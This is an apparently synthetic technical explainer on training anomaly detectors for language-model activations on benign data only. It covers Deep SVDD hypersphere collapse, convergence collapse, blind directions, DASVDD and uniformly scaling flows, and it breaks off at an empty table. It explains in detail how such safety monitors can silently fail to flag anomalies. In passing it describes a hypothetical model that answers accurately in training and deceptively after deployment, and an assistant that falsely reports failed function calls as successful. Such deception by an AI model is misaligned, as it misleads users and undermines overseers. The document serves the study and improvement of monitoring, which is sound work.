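# Avoiding degenerate solutions when training detectors of abnormal model internals on normal data only

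## Training a detector on normal activations, and how it can fail without a high loss

An activation monitor is a program that checks a neural network's internal computations for signs of trouble as the network runs. Some monitors learn from examples of trouble, while others learn only from examples of normal operation and raise an alarm when an input produces internal computations unlike those in the examples. Researchers call the second approach anomaly detection, and they call a detector trained this way a one-class detector.

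Training a detector only on normal activations avoids the need to collect examples of misbehaviour first. The training algorithm adjusts the detector to minimise a measure of error, called the training loss, on the normal examples. But several common designs can reach the lowest possible loss while leaving the detector unable to tell anomalies from normal activations, and this failure is not visible in the loss curve.

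### Activations, scores and thresholds

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, each vector has 4,096 entries. Benign data are inputs that the developer trusts to show normal behaviour, together with the activations they produce. The amount needed varies widely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains on roughly ten thousand chat prompts, while *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) calibrates its monitor on 200 clean examples.

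The developer uses the benign data to build an anomaly score, a number that should be higher the less an input resembles that data. A classic choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from the benign mean with each direction rescaled by how much the benign data vary along it. A deviation of a given size therefore raises the score more in directions where benign activations vary little. Min and colleagues apply a version of this distance to the change in activations from one layer to the next. They report that the most informative anomalies appear in dimensions where clean processing produces little variation, so the rescaling amplifies them.

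The operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Without examples of anomalies, the operator has to set the threshold using benign data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, set theirs so that 1% of safe test conversations exceed it. Min and colleagues aim for a false-alarm rate of 10%, but on models with implanted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on) the actual rate was 12% to 16%.

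Detection rates depend on where the operator puts the threshold. To compare scores without fixing one, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal input, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(anomaly scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. Computing AUROC requires labelled anomalies, so a developer can use it to test a one-class detector but not to train one.

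### Why train without examples of misbehaviour

The main alternative is a probe, a small classifier (usually linear) trained on activations with labels such as "honest" and "deceptive". Probes usually perform better when the labels match the threat. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on activations from six language models, and the probe did better on all six. The reason to train only on benign data is that labels do not cover every threat. Chen and colleagues point out that new attacks and new categories of harm keep appearing, and that a classifier trained on a fixed set of unsafe examples may generalise poorly to them.

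Feng and colleagues trained guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that deliberately left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, scheming and extreme sycophancy. At a threshold that flags 1% of safe conversations, a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kind it had trained on, but on average only about 31% of those from the seven missing kinds. In one of the seven, the assistant deceives the user about function calls, for instance by reporting success after a call has failed. The guard model caught only 0.6% of these. Function calls in its training data always succeed and are labeled "safe", so training encouraged the classifier to treat them as harmless.

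Linear probes on activations have a similar weakness to guard models, which classify text. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for deception on contrasting pairs of instructions. A single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, whereas picking the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. They advise deciding which threat matters and deploying a probe matched to it, which is sound but only helps when the threat is known.

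Strategic deception, the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, is also hard to label. It means systematically trying to create a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label this way. A model trained to misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears may be strategically deceiving its developers, or it may just have a conditioned response to the phrase. The same ambiguity arises when a model is told to play a deceptive character. Training on benign data only partly solves the labelling problem, because measuring the detector's AUROC on strategic deception still requires examples of it.

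*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) distinguishes offline from online detection. In the offline setting, the developer has unlabelled inputs from deployment as well as trusted data, and can improve the detector as bad cases accumulate. In the online setting, the developer has only trusted data, and the detector has to catch a behaviour the first time it occurs. Only the online setting is relevant to a failure that could do its damage in a single occurrence, and degenerate solutions are mainly a problem in that setting.

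### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The idea of applying anomaly detection to the reasons for a model's output, not just to its inputs, comes from Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. In Christiano's example, a model predicts what cameras watching a diamond in a vault will show. In the training examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because a thief has swapped in a fake or tampered with the camera. The computation behind that prediction should differ, and a detector might pick up the difference even if no one has specified what a theft looks like.

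Christiano takes a function f (a model together with some property of its output), a set of normal inputs on which f varies around its mean, and a new input x\*. The task is to determine how much of the deviation of f(x\*) from the mean has the same explanation as the variation on normal inputs. This differs from detecting strange inputs, because a model can process an ordinary input abnormally or a strange input normally.

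The same pattern applies to deception. A model might pursue a goal of its own and give accurate answers during training because accuracy keeps it in use. After deployment, it might judge that false answers no longer put its use at risk, and start giving them. Both behaviours may use the same parts of the network, but the Alignment Research Center hopes that different mechanisms drive the variation in the answers in each case, so that a detector would flag the switch as an anomaly when it happens.

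Jenner and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is no generally accepted definition of an "anomalous mechanism" yet. They describe the practical task as sorting a stream of untrusted inputs as normal or anomalous, given a model and a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal. If the untrusted inputs had anomaly labels, the task would be ordinary supervised learning.

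In practice, most experimenters look for statistical outliers among the activations as a cruder substitute for "reasons". Johnston and colleagues found that this can go wrong in language models fine-tuned to answer correctly when a character called Alice appears in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when the character is Bob. A detector fitted to trusted "Alice" activations could succeed just by detecting the change of name. When the experimenters used sixteen names for each role and tested the detector on names absent from its training data, detection became harder on most of the datasets they compared, so some of the earlier success had come from the names rather than the faulty reasoning.

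### Encoder, target, predictor and score

Most trained detectors of this kind share one template. Write x for an activation vector from the monitored model. An encoder f, the trainable part of the detector, turns x into an embedding, which is another vector. A target T(x) is the value the detector should output or predict. Some designs add a predictor h, a small extra network that maps the embedding on one branch to the embedding on the other. The score is the squared distance between output and target, and the training loss is the average score over the benign data:

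score s(x) = ‖h(f(x)) − T(x)‖²  
training loss = average of s(x) over benign x

If a design has no predictor, h returns the embedding unchanged. In designs that reconstruct the activation itself, f is the whole trained network, from input to reconstruction.

The template is meant to work because a network fitted to benign data should match the target on benign inputs and miss it on anomalies. But the loss does not penalize matching the target on anomalies, since it includes only benign inputs and is lowest when their scores are zero. Scores on other inputs depend on which parts of the template training can change.

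*Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization* (De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the target T(x) is a predetermined function of the input. Its data are tables of measurements rather than language-model activations, but the template applies directly to activations. For an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, T(x) = x. Deep SVDD, an influential one-class method, uses the same fixed point c as the target for every input.

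Haselhorst and colleagues use a fixed-target detector for language models. They fine-tune a publicly available model to reproduce the activations of a suspect model, which may contain a hidden behaviour, on benign prompts. A new prompt's score is the remaining difference between the two models' activations on that prompt. The suspect model stays frozen and only supplies targets, which the defender can compute once and store.

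Other systems produce the target with a second network whose weights also change during training. In *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025) describe a family of these systems from research on learning without labels. An encoder and predictor are trained to match the output of a target encoder that receives a differently distorted version of the same input. Developers usually apply a stop-gradient, which treats the target as constant when computing the weight update. With this design, an activation monitor could predict, for example, an abstract summary of a later layer instead of all 4,096 raw numbers.

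| Detector | Encoder | Target | Can a constant output reach zero loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Fixed rescaling, computed once from benign data | Benign mean, rescaled | No: gradient training changes nothing |
| Deep SVDD | Trained | One fixed point for all inputs | Yes: the encoder outputs that point for every input |
| Autoencoder on activations | Trained | The activation itself | No: the target varies between inputs |
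| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Trained second model | Activations of the frozen suspect model | No: the target varies between inputs |
| Two-branch system | Trained, usually with a predictor | Output of a second network that also changes | Yes: both branches output the same vector |

The monitored language model is frozen in every row, because training changes only the monitor's weights. A monitor that predicts raw activations therefore cannot make its target constant. If it output a constant, its loss would be at least the total variance of the target, and any network that tracked the target even roughly would do better. A monitor that trains its own target encoder can make the target constant. The encoder and the predictor can then output the same vector for every input, which gives zero loss on any data.

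Freezing the target does not by itself prevent a degenerate solution. Deep SVDD's target is frozen but identical for all inputs, so an encoder that ignores its input can match it exactly. A target that varies with the input, and that training cannot make constant, protects against this.

### Degenerate solutions in a three-coordinate example

A degenerate solution is a setting of the detector's weights that minimises the training loss but gives the score the same distribution on anomalies as on benign inputs, so the AUROC is 0.5. Whether a solution is degenerate depends on the set of anomalies, because a detector can be useless against one kind and good against another.

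Suppose each activation has three coordinates. Benign activations are (a, b, 0) and anomalies are (a, b, 3), where a and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The first two coordinates have the same distribution in both groups, so only the third distinguishes them. Using the third coordinate as the anomaly score gives an AUROC of 1, and any threshold between 0 and 3 catches every anomaly with no false alarms.

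Even a crude score that needs no training, the squared distance from the origin, works well here. It equals a² + b² for benign inputs and a² + b² + 9 for anomalies, and its AUROC is about 0.994. A threshold of 9.21 flags 1% of benign inputs and about 90% of anomalies.

Now compare two trained detectors:

- A constant encoder outputs the point c for every input, and its target is c. Every input scores 0.
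- A perfect copying network outputs exactly the activation it receives, and its target is that activation. Every input scores 0.

Both have a training loss of zero, the lowest possible, but they give anomalies the same score as benign inputs. Every comparison between an anomaly and a benign input is therefore a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold flags either all inputs or none.

A network that copies the first two coordinates and always outputs 0 for the third also has zero loss, because the third coordinate of every benign activation is 0. On an anomaly it outputs (a, b, 0) where the target is (a, b, 3), which gives a score of 9, and its AUROC is 1. This network and the copying network give the same output on every possible benign input, so no amount of benign data, and no statistic computed from benign outputs, can distinguish the useful network from the useless one. Which one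 training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

### Four ways to lose the anomaly

**Constant collapse** occurs when the encoder gives every input the same output. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) call it complete collapse in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*. In their field, image representation learning, a system reaches this trivial solution if it is trained only to give two distorted versions of the same picture similar embeddings. It is also the easiest failure to notice if someone checks the embeddings as well as the loss, because the embeddings' variance across inputs is zero.

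**Dimensional collapse** is a partial version. The embeddings vary, but they fill only a few of the available dimensions. The test Jing and colleagues use is to compute the covariance matrix of the embeddings over many inputs,

C = (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

where zᵢ is the embedding of input i and z̄ is the mean embedding, and then to examine its singular values, which measure the spread along each independent direction. A value near zero marks a collapsed dimension. Constant collapse makes them all zero. The experimenters trained SimCLR, an image system whose loss explicitly pushes different pictures apart, and found that a number of the 128 singular values had still dropped to zero.

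In anomaly detection, a low singular value on benign data does not prove that the detector will miss anomalies. The benign activations in the example have singular values 1, 1 and 0, because their third coordinate is always 0. An encoder that copies them exactly shows one "collapsed" dimension even though it has lost nothing. An encoder that keeps only the first and third coordinates maps benign data to (a, 0), which fills one dimension out of two, yet its second output separates the anomalies perfectly. A low singular value is therefore a reason to compare the embedding with the activations that went into it.

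**Convergence collapse** occurs when a detector trained to copy a fixed target also reproduces that target on anomalies, so its error no longer separates them from normal inputs. De Melo Costa and colleagues, who named the failure, prove that if the network can represent the target function exactly and training drives the loss to zero, its output matches the target everywhere in the region that the training inputs cover, and the AUROC within that region is exactly one half.

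The proof applies to anomalies only if the training inputs cover the regions where anomalies lie. Some detectors meet this condition because their training adds noise that spreads the inputs out, but an autoencoder trained on clean benign data does not. In the example, the benign inputs cover only the plane where the third coordinate is 0 and the anomalies lie off that plane, so training could still produce either the copying network or the useful one. For such detectors, the evidence that networks tend towards copying is experimental and comes from tabular data.

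Constant collapse and convergence collapse are easy to confuse because both end with a score of zero everywhere. But in convergence collapse, the copying network still produces varied outputs, so it passes any check on the variance of its embeddings.

A **blind direction** is a direction in activation space along which anomalies differ from benign data but the detector's score does not change. A detector can have one even if its embeddings have not collapsed. Suppose an encoder keeps the first two coordinates of the example, a and b, and drops the third, and the score is the squared distance from the origin, a² + b². The embeddings spread evenly across both dimensions and the scores vary from input to input, but the AUROC is 0.5 because a² + b² has the same distribution in benign and anomalous data.

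Training on benign data gives little protection. If the encoder is linear, its weights on the third coordinate always multiply zero, so they don't affect the loss and receive no gradient from it. Whether the trained encoder responds to that coordinate depends largely on its starting weights.

Research on classifiers describes the same problem under other names. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses "feature collapse" for cases where a network maps some abnormal inputs onto the features of normal ones, so a score computed from those features cannot tell them apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues more generally that only a few feature dimensions help to separate anomalies, and that a model typically cannot infer which ones without access to anomalies. If so, a detector trained only on benign data will miss some anomalies. Min and colleagues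 observed that anomalies in language models concentrate where benign activations vary little, which partly addresses the problem by suggesting where to look before any anomaly has been found. However, this pattern was seen in backdoors and other known attacks, and a new kind of misbehaviour may not follow it.

### Overfitting and false alarms are different problems

A detector overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on fresh examples from the same source. The standard check is to hold back some benign data and compare the losses. A degenerate detector passes this check because its fault lies in the objective, not the sample size. The constant encoder and the copying network, for example, both have zero loss on held-out benign inputs. De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the point on tabular data. As one of their detectors trained, its error on held-out normal records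 stayed close to its error on the training records. The median difference was 0.01, far smaller than the gap a working detector has to keep between normal records and anomalies. More benign data therefore fixes overfitting but does not fix a degenerate detector.

The opposite error is a false alarm, a high score on an unfamiliar but harmless input. The Alignment Research Center post discusses this possibility. A detector trained only on days when nobody tried to rob the vault might score a new way of defending the diamond as highly as a tampered camera.

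Feng and colleagues combined a guard model with a Mahalanobis distance fitted to language-model activations from safe conversations in the training set, then ran the combined monitor on harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. It flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. After they added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance, false alarms fell to 7.6%, and average detection of unsafe conversations, across the familiar kind and the seven missing ones, stayed at 44.8%.

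An operator who sees false alarms on the Swahili conversations can inspect them and add a few to the benign set. But a detector stuck at a score of zero raises no alarms, so the operator can't tell its log from that of a working monitor that has raised none.

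## Constant outputs in one-class networks

Constant collapse is easiest to study in Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map every input to the same point. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep One-Class Classification* (2018), proved that certain network designs allow a constant output, and left those designs out of their detector. Later methods allow these designs but change the loss or the type of network so that a constant output is no longer optimal.

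### The Deep SVDD objective

SVDD stands for support vector data description, an older method that draws the smallest possible sphere around the normal data. Deep SVDD trains an encoder f so that the embeddings of normal inputs lie close to a centre c:

training loss = (1/n) Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²  
score s(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖²

Here n is the number of training examples and Wˡ is the weight matrix of layer l. The last term of the loss, called weight decay, penalises large weights. Ruff and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁶, so this term has little influence. A variant also trains the sphere's radius and penalises only points outside the sphere. It has the same constant solutions, with a radius of zero.

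The idea is that an encoder can map varied normal inputs close to one point only by discarding their differences and keeping what they have in common, so an anomaly that lacks the common features should land further away. But the loss does not measure whether the encoder keeps any information about the inputs.

The three-coordinate example shows what minimising this loss does to a simple encoder. Let the encoder be linear with a single output, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + β, where β is a bias (a trainable constant that does not depend on the input). Benign activations are (a, b, 0), so without weight decay the loss is

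w₁² + w₂² + (β − c)²

Its minimum is at w₁ = w₂ = 0 and β = c, where every benign input produces the output c. As before, w₃ has no effect on the loss, so it keeps its starting value. An anomaly (a, b, 3) then scores 9w₃² and a benign input scores 0, which gives an AUROC of 1 unless w₃ started at zero.

An output that is constant on benign data is therefore not always degenerate. The detector still works if anomalies differ from benign data along a direction in which benign data do not vary, and the encoder keeps some weight on that direction. But gradient descent shrinks each weight at a rate proportional to the benign variance along its direction, so if benign activations vary even slightly along the third coordinate, enough training also drives w₃ toward zero. Weight decay does the same even if they do not vary at all.

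### Three ways to reach a constant output

Ruff and colleagues call collapse to a constant output "hypersphere collapse", because the sphere around the data shrinks to a point. They prove that three features of a Deep SVDD system allow it.

If every weight and bias is zero, each layer outputs the same value for every input, so the network outputs a constant c₀. If the centre c equals c₀, the distances in the loss and the weight decay are all zero, which gives the lowest possible loss. For a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, z), c₀ is the zero vector, so the developer must choose a nonzero centre. The developer must also keep the centre fixed during training, because otherwise gradient descent can move c to c₀ while the weights shrink. Before Deep SVDD training began, Ruff and colleagues ran some training data through the network and fixed c at the mean of the outputs.

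**Bias terms.** A layer with a bias computes σ(Wz + b), where z is the previous layer's output and σ is the activation function. If W is zero, the layer outputs σ(b) for every input. Training can then set b and the weights of the later layers so that the network always outputs the centre c, for any c within its range, so moving the centre does not prevent this solution.

The proof of the bias result omits weight decay. If only an early layer has a bias, the later layers need nonzero weights to turn σ(b) into c, and those weights add to the loss. The constant solution then has a small positive loss and may not be the exact minimum. But if the output layer has a bias, training can set every weight to zero and the output bias to c. The total loss is then zero, because weight decay in the Deep SVDD objective applies to weights but not biases.

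**Bounded activation functions.** Suppose σ levels off at a nonzero value, as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) does at 1, and one of the unit's inputs is positive for all the training data. A large weight on that input, with zeros elsewhere, brings the unit's output close to that value for every training example. With tanh, if the input is always at least 0.5 and the weight is 20, the output is within about four billionths of 1. The next layer can use this nearly constant output as a bias. ReLU does not have this problem because its only bound is 0.

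Ruff and colleagues therefore removed all biases, used leaky ReLU units and started from the encoder of an autoencoder already trained on the normal data. They tested the detector on two standard image datasets, treating each of the ten classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalies. On MNIST's handwritten digits, its mean AUROC was 0.948, compared with 0.913 for a one-class support vector machine, an older method with no neural network. On CIFAR-10's photographs, both methods scored 0.648. These 2018 results show that a bias-free detector could be trained on images, but they provide little evidence about activations.

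### A constant that misses the centre

The restrictions prevent the network from outputting c for every input, but they do not guarantee that the best remaining solution is useful. If the linear encoder in the example has no bias and c = 1, the loss becomes w₁² + w₂² + 1, which is again smallest at w₁ = w₂ = 0. Every benign input then produces the output 0 and scores 1.

An anomaly scores (3w₃ − 1)². If w₃ started at −0.2, the anomaly scores 2.56 and the AUROC is 1. If w₃ started at 0.2, the anomaly scores 0.16, which is lower than every benign input's score, and the AUROC is 0. The sign of one random starting weight therefore determines whether the detector ranks every anomaly above or below every benign input. A network with several layers is more flexible than this encoder, but its loss contains no more information about the unused direction.

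Deep SVDD was similarly unstable on language models. Chen and colleagues trained it on activations from safe inputs and tested it on harmful requests, toxic language and adversarial attacks. Its mean AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.665 across six models, compared with 0.756 to 0.914 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Llama-3-8B, its AUROC averaged 0.475, with a standard deviation of 0.183 across five training runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that Deep SVDD's training cannot find a useful representation in this setting.

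Their figures do not establish that collapse to a constant output is the cause. An exactly constant encoder would give every input the same score, and so an AUROC of 0.5 in every run. The spread between runs therefore suggests that scores still differed between inputs. But a nearly collapsed encoder can still rank inputs by tiny leftover differences, and its AUROC could fall on either side of 0.5. Comparing the variance of the embeddings before and after training would help to show whether the encoder had nearly collapsed.

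### Monitors built from transformer parts

A developer who builds an activation monitor from standard transformer components will break the conditions of Ruff and colleagues in several places. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) gives the usual formula for a transformer's feed-forward block:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

If W₂ is zero, the block outputs b₂ for every input. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, usually ends by multiplying each entry by a learned scale and adding a learned shift. If the scale is zero, the layer outputs the shift for every input. The shift acts as a bias but often goes by another name in code, so a developer who removes biases only from the linear layers can easily miss it.

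| Part of the monitor | How it can supply a constant | Change that prevents this |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer with a bias | Zero weights leave only the bias | Remove the bias |
| Normalisation with a learned shift | A zero scale leaves only the shift | Remove the shift |
| Sigmoid or tanh unit | A large weight pushes it to its limit | Use ReLU or leaky ReLU |
| Input coordinate with a constant nonzero value | A weight on that coordinate acts as a bias | Subtract the benign mean from the inputs |

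Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, do not prevent constant outputs. They carry information past a constant block, but an output layer with zero weights and a bias still discards it. The activation functions common in transformers are less of a concern. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, grows without limit for large positive inputs and approaches 0 for large negative ones, so it does not level off at a nonzero constant.

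The last row of the table matters because language-model activations can contain such coordinates. Some models produce "massive activations", a few entries far larger than the rest. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition, a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. It also cites earlier findings that these values sit in a few fixed dimensions, stay constant whatever the input, and act as biases inside the model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the vectors containing them keep almost the same size and direction across tasks and inputs. A bias-free monitor that reads these vectors could use the constant entry as its own bias. Massive activations occur only at certain tokens, so a monitor that reads other tokens may never encounter one.

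Normalisation can also make a constant output possible without any learned shift, because it gives every vector the same length. The average of |u·x| over many random directions u is proportional to the length of x, and a pair of ReLU units can compute |u·x| exactly. A bias-free layer that averages over 1,000 such directions would therefore give the same output for every normalised vector, to within about 2%. Removing biases therefore does not rule out a nearly constant output when the inputs are normalised, though it is an open question whether gradient descent would find this solution.

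### Adding a reconstruction loss

Restricting the architecture also limits what a detector can learn, so researchers have looked for alternatives. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, still describe Deep SVDD as prone to collapse. Their remedy uses a small set of labelled anomalies, which a developer with only benign data does not have. Other remedies need no labels: Chong and colleagues penalise low variance within each training batch, and other methods require the embedding to retain enough information to reconstruct the input.

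Hojjati and Armanfard (2021), in *DASVDD*, take the second approach. They add a decoder g, a network that tries to recover the input from the embedding, and use the same formula for the score and, averaged over the normal data, for the training loss:

s(x) = ‖g(f(x)) − x‖² + γ‖f(x) − c‖²

If the encoder f is constant, the decoder g receives no information about the input. Its best output is then the mean of the training data, and the reconstruction error equals the data's total variance, which is 2 in the three-coordinate example. If the encoder retains a and b, the decoder can rebuild every benign input exactly, so a constant no longer gives the lowest loss. Hojjati and Armanfard could therefore keep the biases and train the centre along with the network. They used 90% of each batch to update the network and the other 10% to update the centre.

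The number γ balances the two terms. Hojjati and Armanfard calculate it before training, as the average ratio of reconstruction error to squared distance over several randomly initialised networks. It ranged from 0.28 on clothing images to about 714 on a table of medical records. When they raised γ to 1,000 with ships as the normal class in CIFAR-10, AUROC fell substantially. They compare this setting to removing the reconstruction term.

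On average, DASVDD outperformed Deep SVDD on all five datasets, with a mean AUROC of 0.977 against 0.948 on MNIST and 0.665 against 0.648 on CIFAR-10. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reconstruction term, because DASVDD used fully connected networks with biases and the original Deep SVDD used small convolutional networks without biases.

The reconstruction term prevents a constant output but not a shrinking embedding. Suppose the encoder outputs (0.01a, 0.01b), c is the origin, and the decoder multiplies by 100. The reconstruction is still perfect on benign inputs, and the distance term falls to 0.0002γ. As the embedding shrinks further, the distance term approaches zero. In the limit, the distance from c adds nothing to the score, and the detector is an ordinary autoencoder. Hojjati and Armanfard report that after the first few iterations the reconstruction term made up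 nearly all of their loss. They attribute this to their learning-rate schedule, but shrinking embeddings would have the same effect.

DASVDD therefore reduces the risk of constant collapse, but like other autoencoders, it may learn to copy anomalies as well as normal data. An encoder narrower than its input makes exact copying harder. Hojjati and Armanfard found that performance changed little even when the embedding was larger than the input, and they credit the distance term with discouraging copying. However, the term cannot guarantee this, because the embedding can shrink with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

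Detection can also depend on whether the reconstruction error is part of the score or only of the training loss. *Shrinking the Haystack* (2026) applies Deep SVDD to spacecraft measurements to find thin layers of electric current in space. Its training loss includes a reconstruction term with a weight of 0.25 to prevent collapse, but its score is only the distance from c. In the three-coordinate example, an encoder that drops the third coordinate has zero reconstruction error on benign inputs, but the distance score has an AUROC of 0.5. Including the reconstruction error in the score would add 9 to the score of every anomaly and leave benign scores unchanged.

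### Using an invertible encoder

An invertible encoder maps different inputs to different embeddings, so it cannot be constant. But it can still place all the data very close to c, for example by multiplying every input by 0.0001. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) uses a loss that also penalises such shrinking.

Their detector is a normalising flow, an invertible network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. Johnston and colleagues trained an ordinary normalising flow on language-model activations, for example, and used its output as a feature for anomaly detection. A flow assigns a probability density to each input by the change-of-variables formula:

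p(x) = q(f(x)) · |det J(x)|

Here q is the density of the simple distribution and J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f expands or shrinks a small volume around x. In a uniformly scaling flow this factor is the same for every x, so the formula can use |det J| instead of |det J(x)|.

For the simple distribution, Abu Zaid and colleagues choose a normal distribution centred on c with a variance of ½ in each direction. In d dimensions its density is

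q(z) = π^(−d/2) · exp(−‖z − c‖²)

Taking the negative logarithm of p(x) gives

−ln p(x) = ‖f(x) − c‖² − ln |det J| + (d/2) ln π

Flows are trained by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average of this quantity over the benign data. The last term is a constant, and the determinant does not depend on x, so the loss is

training loss = average of ‖f(x) − c‖² − ln |det J|

The first part is the Deep SVDD loss without weight decay. The second part rises without limit as the determinant approaches zero.

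The effect is clearest with one coordinate that has mean 0 and variance 1. Let c = 0 and let the encoder multiply the coordinate by a positive number s. The average squared distance is s² and the determinant is s, so the loss is s² − ln s. Its derivative, 2s − 1/s, is zero at s² = ½, where the loss is about 0.85. At s = 0.01 the loss is about 4.61, whereas the Deep SVDD loss is 0.0001 and keeps falling as s shrinks.

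The same calculation works for any invertible linear encoder f(x) = A(x − μ) + c, where μ is the benign mean. At the minimum, AᵀA = ½Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the benign covariance matrix, so the score equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance. A linear uniformly scaling flow therefore has no advantage over computing the Mahalanobis distance directly, and any advantage must come from nonlinear layers.

Abu Zaid and colleagues build those layers by additive coupling. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves the first part x₁ unchanged, and adds a function of it to the second:

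y₁ = x₁,  y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

Subtracting m(y₁) from y₂ inverts the layer. The determinant is 1 for any m, so m can be an ordinary network with biases and bounded activation functions. Linear layers between the coupling layers mix the coordinates and set the overall scale. However, an invertible network must have as many outputs as inputs, so a monitor for Llama-3-8B would have 4,096 of each unless the developer compressed the activations first. The guarantees would then hold only for the compressed activations.

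The constant determinant also prevents the score from reversing the order of inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues show how this reversal can happen in Deep SVDD. In their example, the data follow a standard normal distribution in d > 2 dimensions, and the encoder places each input at a distance 1/(α‖x‖) from c. The average loss is 1/(α²(d − 2)), which approaches zero as α grows. But the encoder places inputs far from the benign data closest to c, so the most unusual inputs score as the most normal. In a uniformly scaling flow, the score differs only by a constant from −ln p(x), where p(x) is the density the flow has learned. Inputs with lower learned density therefore always score higher, though the accuracy of this ranking depends on how well the flow fits the data.

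### Directions with no benign variance

The determinant term causes a different problem when benign data do not vary in some direction. In the three-coordinate example, let the encoder multiply the first two coordinates by s and the third by t. The benign third coordinate is always 0, so t has no effect on the average distance, and the loss is

2s² − 2 ln s − ln t

The best value of s² is still ½, but the loss falls without limit as t grows. Increasing t from 1 to 1,000 lowers the loss by 6.9, and increasing t from 1 to 1,000,000 lowers it by 13.8.

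This leaves the anomalies in the example detectable, since each one gains 9t² in score, but it harms the rest of the detector. At t = 10,000, a fresh benign input whose third coordinate is 0.001 gains 100 points, while typical benign scores are around 1, so the monitor raises a false alarm. The loss can also fall regardless of how well the flow fits the other directions. *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) studies this problem in models trained by maximum likelihood. *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (2022) illustrates it with data on a curve in a plane, where a model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating around the curve while assigning the wrong probabilities along it.

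Activation monitors are likely to have this problem, especially if they are trained on few examples. Two hundred activation vectors with 4,096 entries each can vary in at most 199 orthogonal directions around their mean, so their sample variance is exactly zero in at least 3,897 other directions.

One remedy is to add random noise to the training data so that every direction has some variance. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the best value of t² in the example is 1/(2σ²), which is finite. However, more noise makes small deviations harder to detect. In tests without added noise, a linear flow trained with σ = 0.05 separates a subtler anomaly, (a, b, 0.3), from benign inputs almost perfectly, but with σ = 0.5 the AUROC drops to about 0.60.

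*From Core to Detail* (2026) reports similar limits for flows trained on images. Its method draws new noise with σ = 0.05 at every training step. With σ below 0.01, two out of three training runs diverged, and with σ above 0.5, the noise began to mask important structure. However, *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* found that adding Gaussian noise and then training as usual did not prevent the problem in practice. Neither result comes from language-model activations, so a developer would have to test several noise levels.

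Abu Zaid and colleagues call the growth of the determinant "exploding determinants" and control it with a log-normal prior, which adds a penalty proportional to the square of ln |det J|. The square eventually outgrows the −ln |det J| term, so the loss has a minimum again. They apply the prior separately to each scale factor in the linear layers. This matters because, if only the total determinant were limited, the encoder could multiply the first two coordinates by 0.01 and the third by 10,000, leaving volume unchanged. The benign embeddings would then shrink almost to a point, and the average distance would approach zero as in Deep SVDD. A flow with a fixed determinant can collapse in the same way.

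### Benchmark results for uniformly scaling flows

Abu Zaid and colleagues tested their approach on photographs of manufactured objects, some with defects. They took three existing detectors that apply ordinary flows to features from pretrained image networks, replaced the flows with uniformly scaling ones, and kept the default settings. The table gives the mean AUROC for recognising defective images, with the standard deviation over three runs.

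| Detector | Dataset | Ordinary flow | Uniformly scaling flow |
|---|---|---|---|
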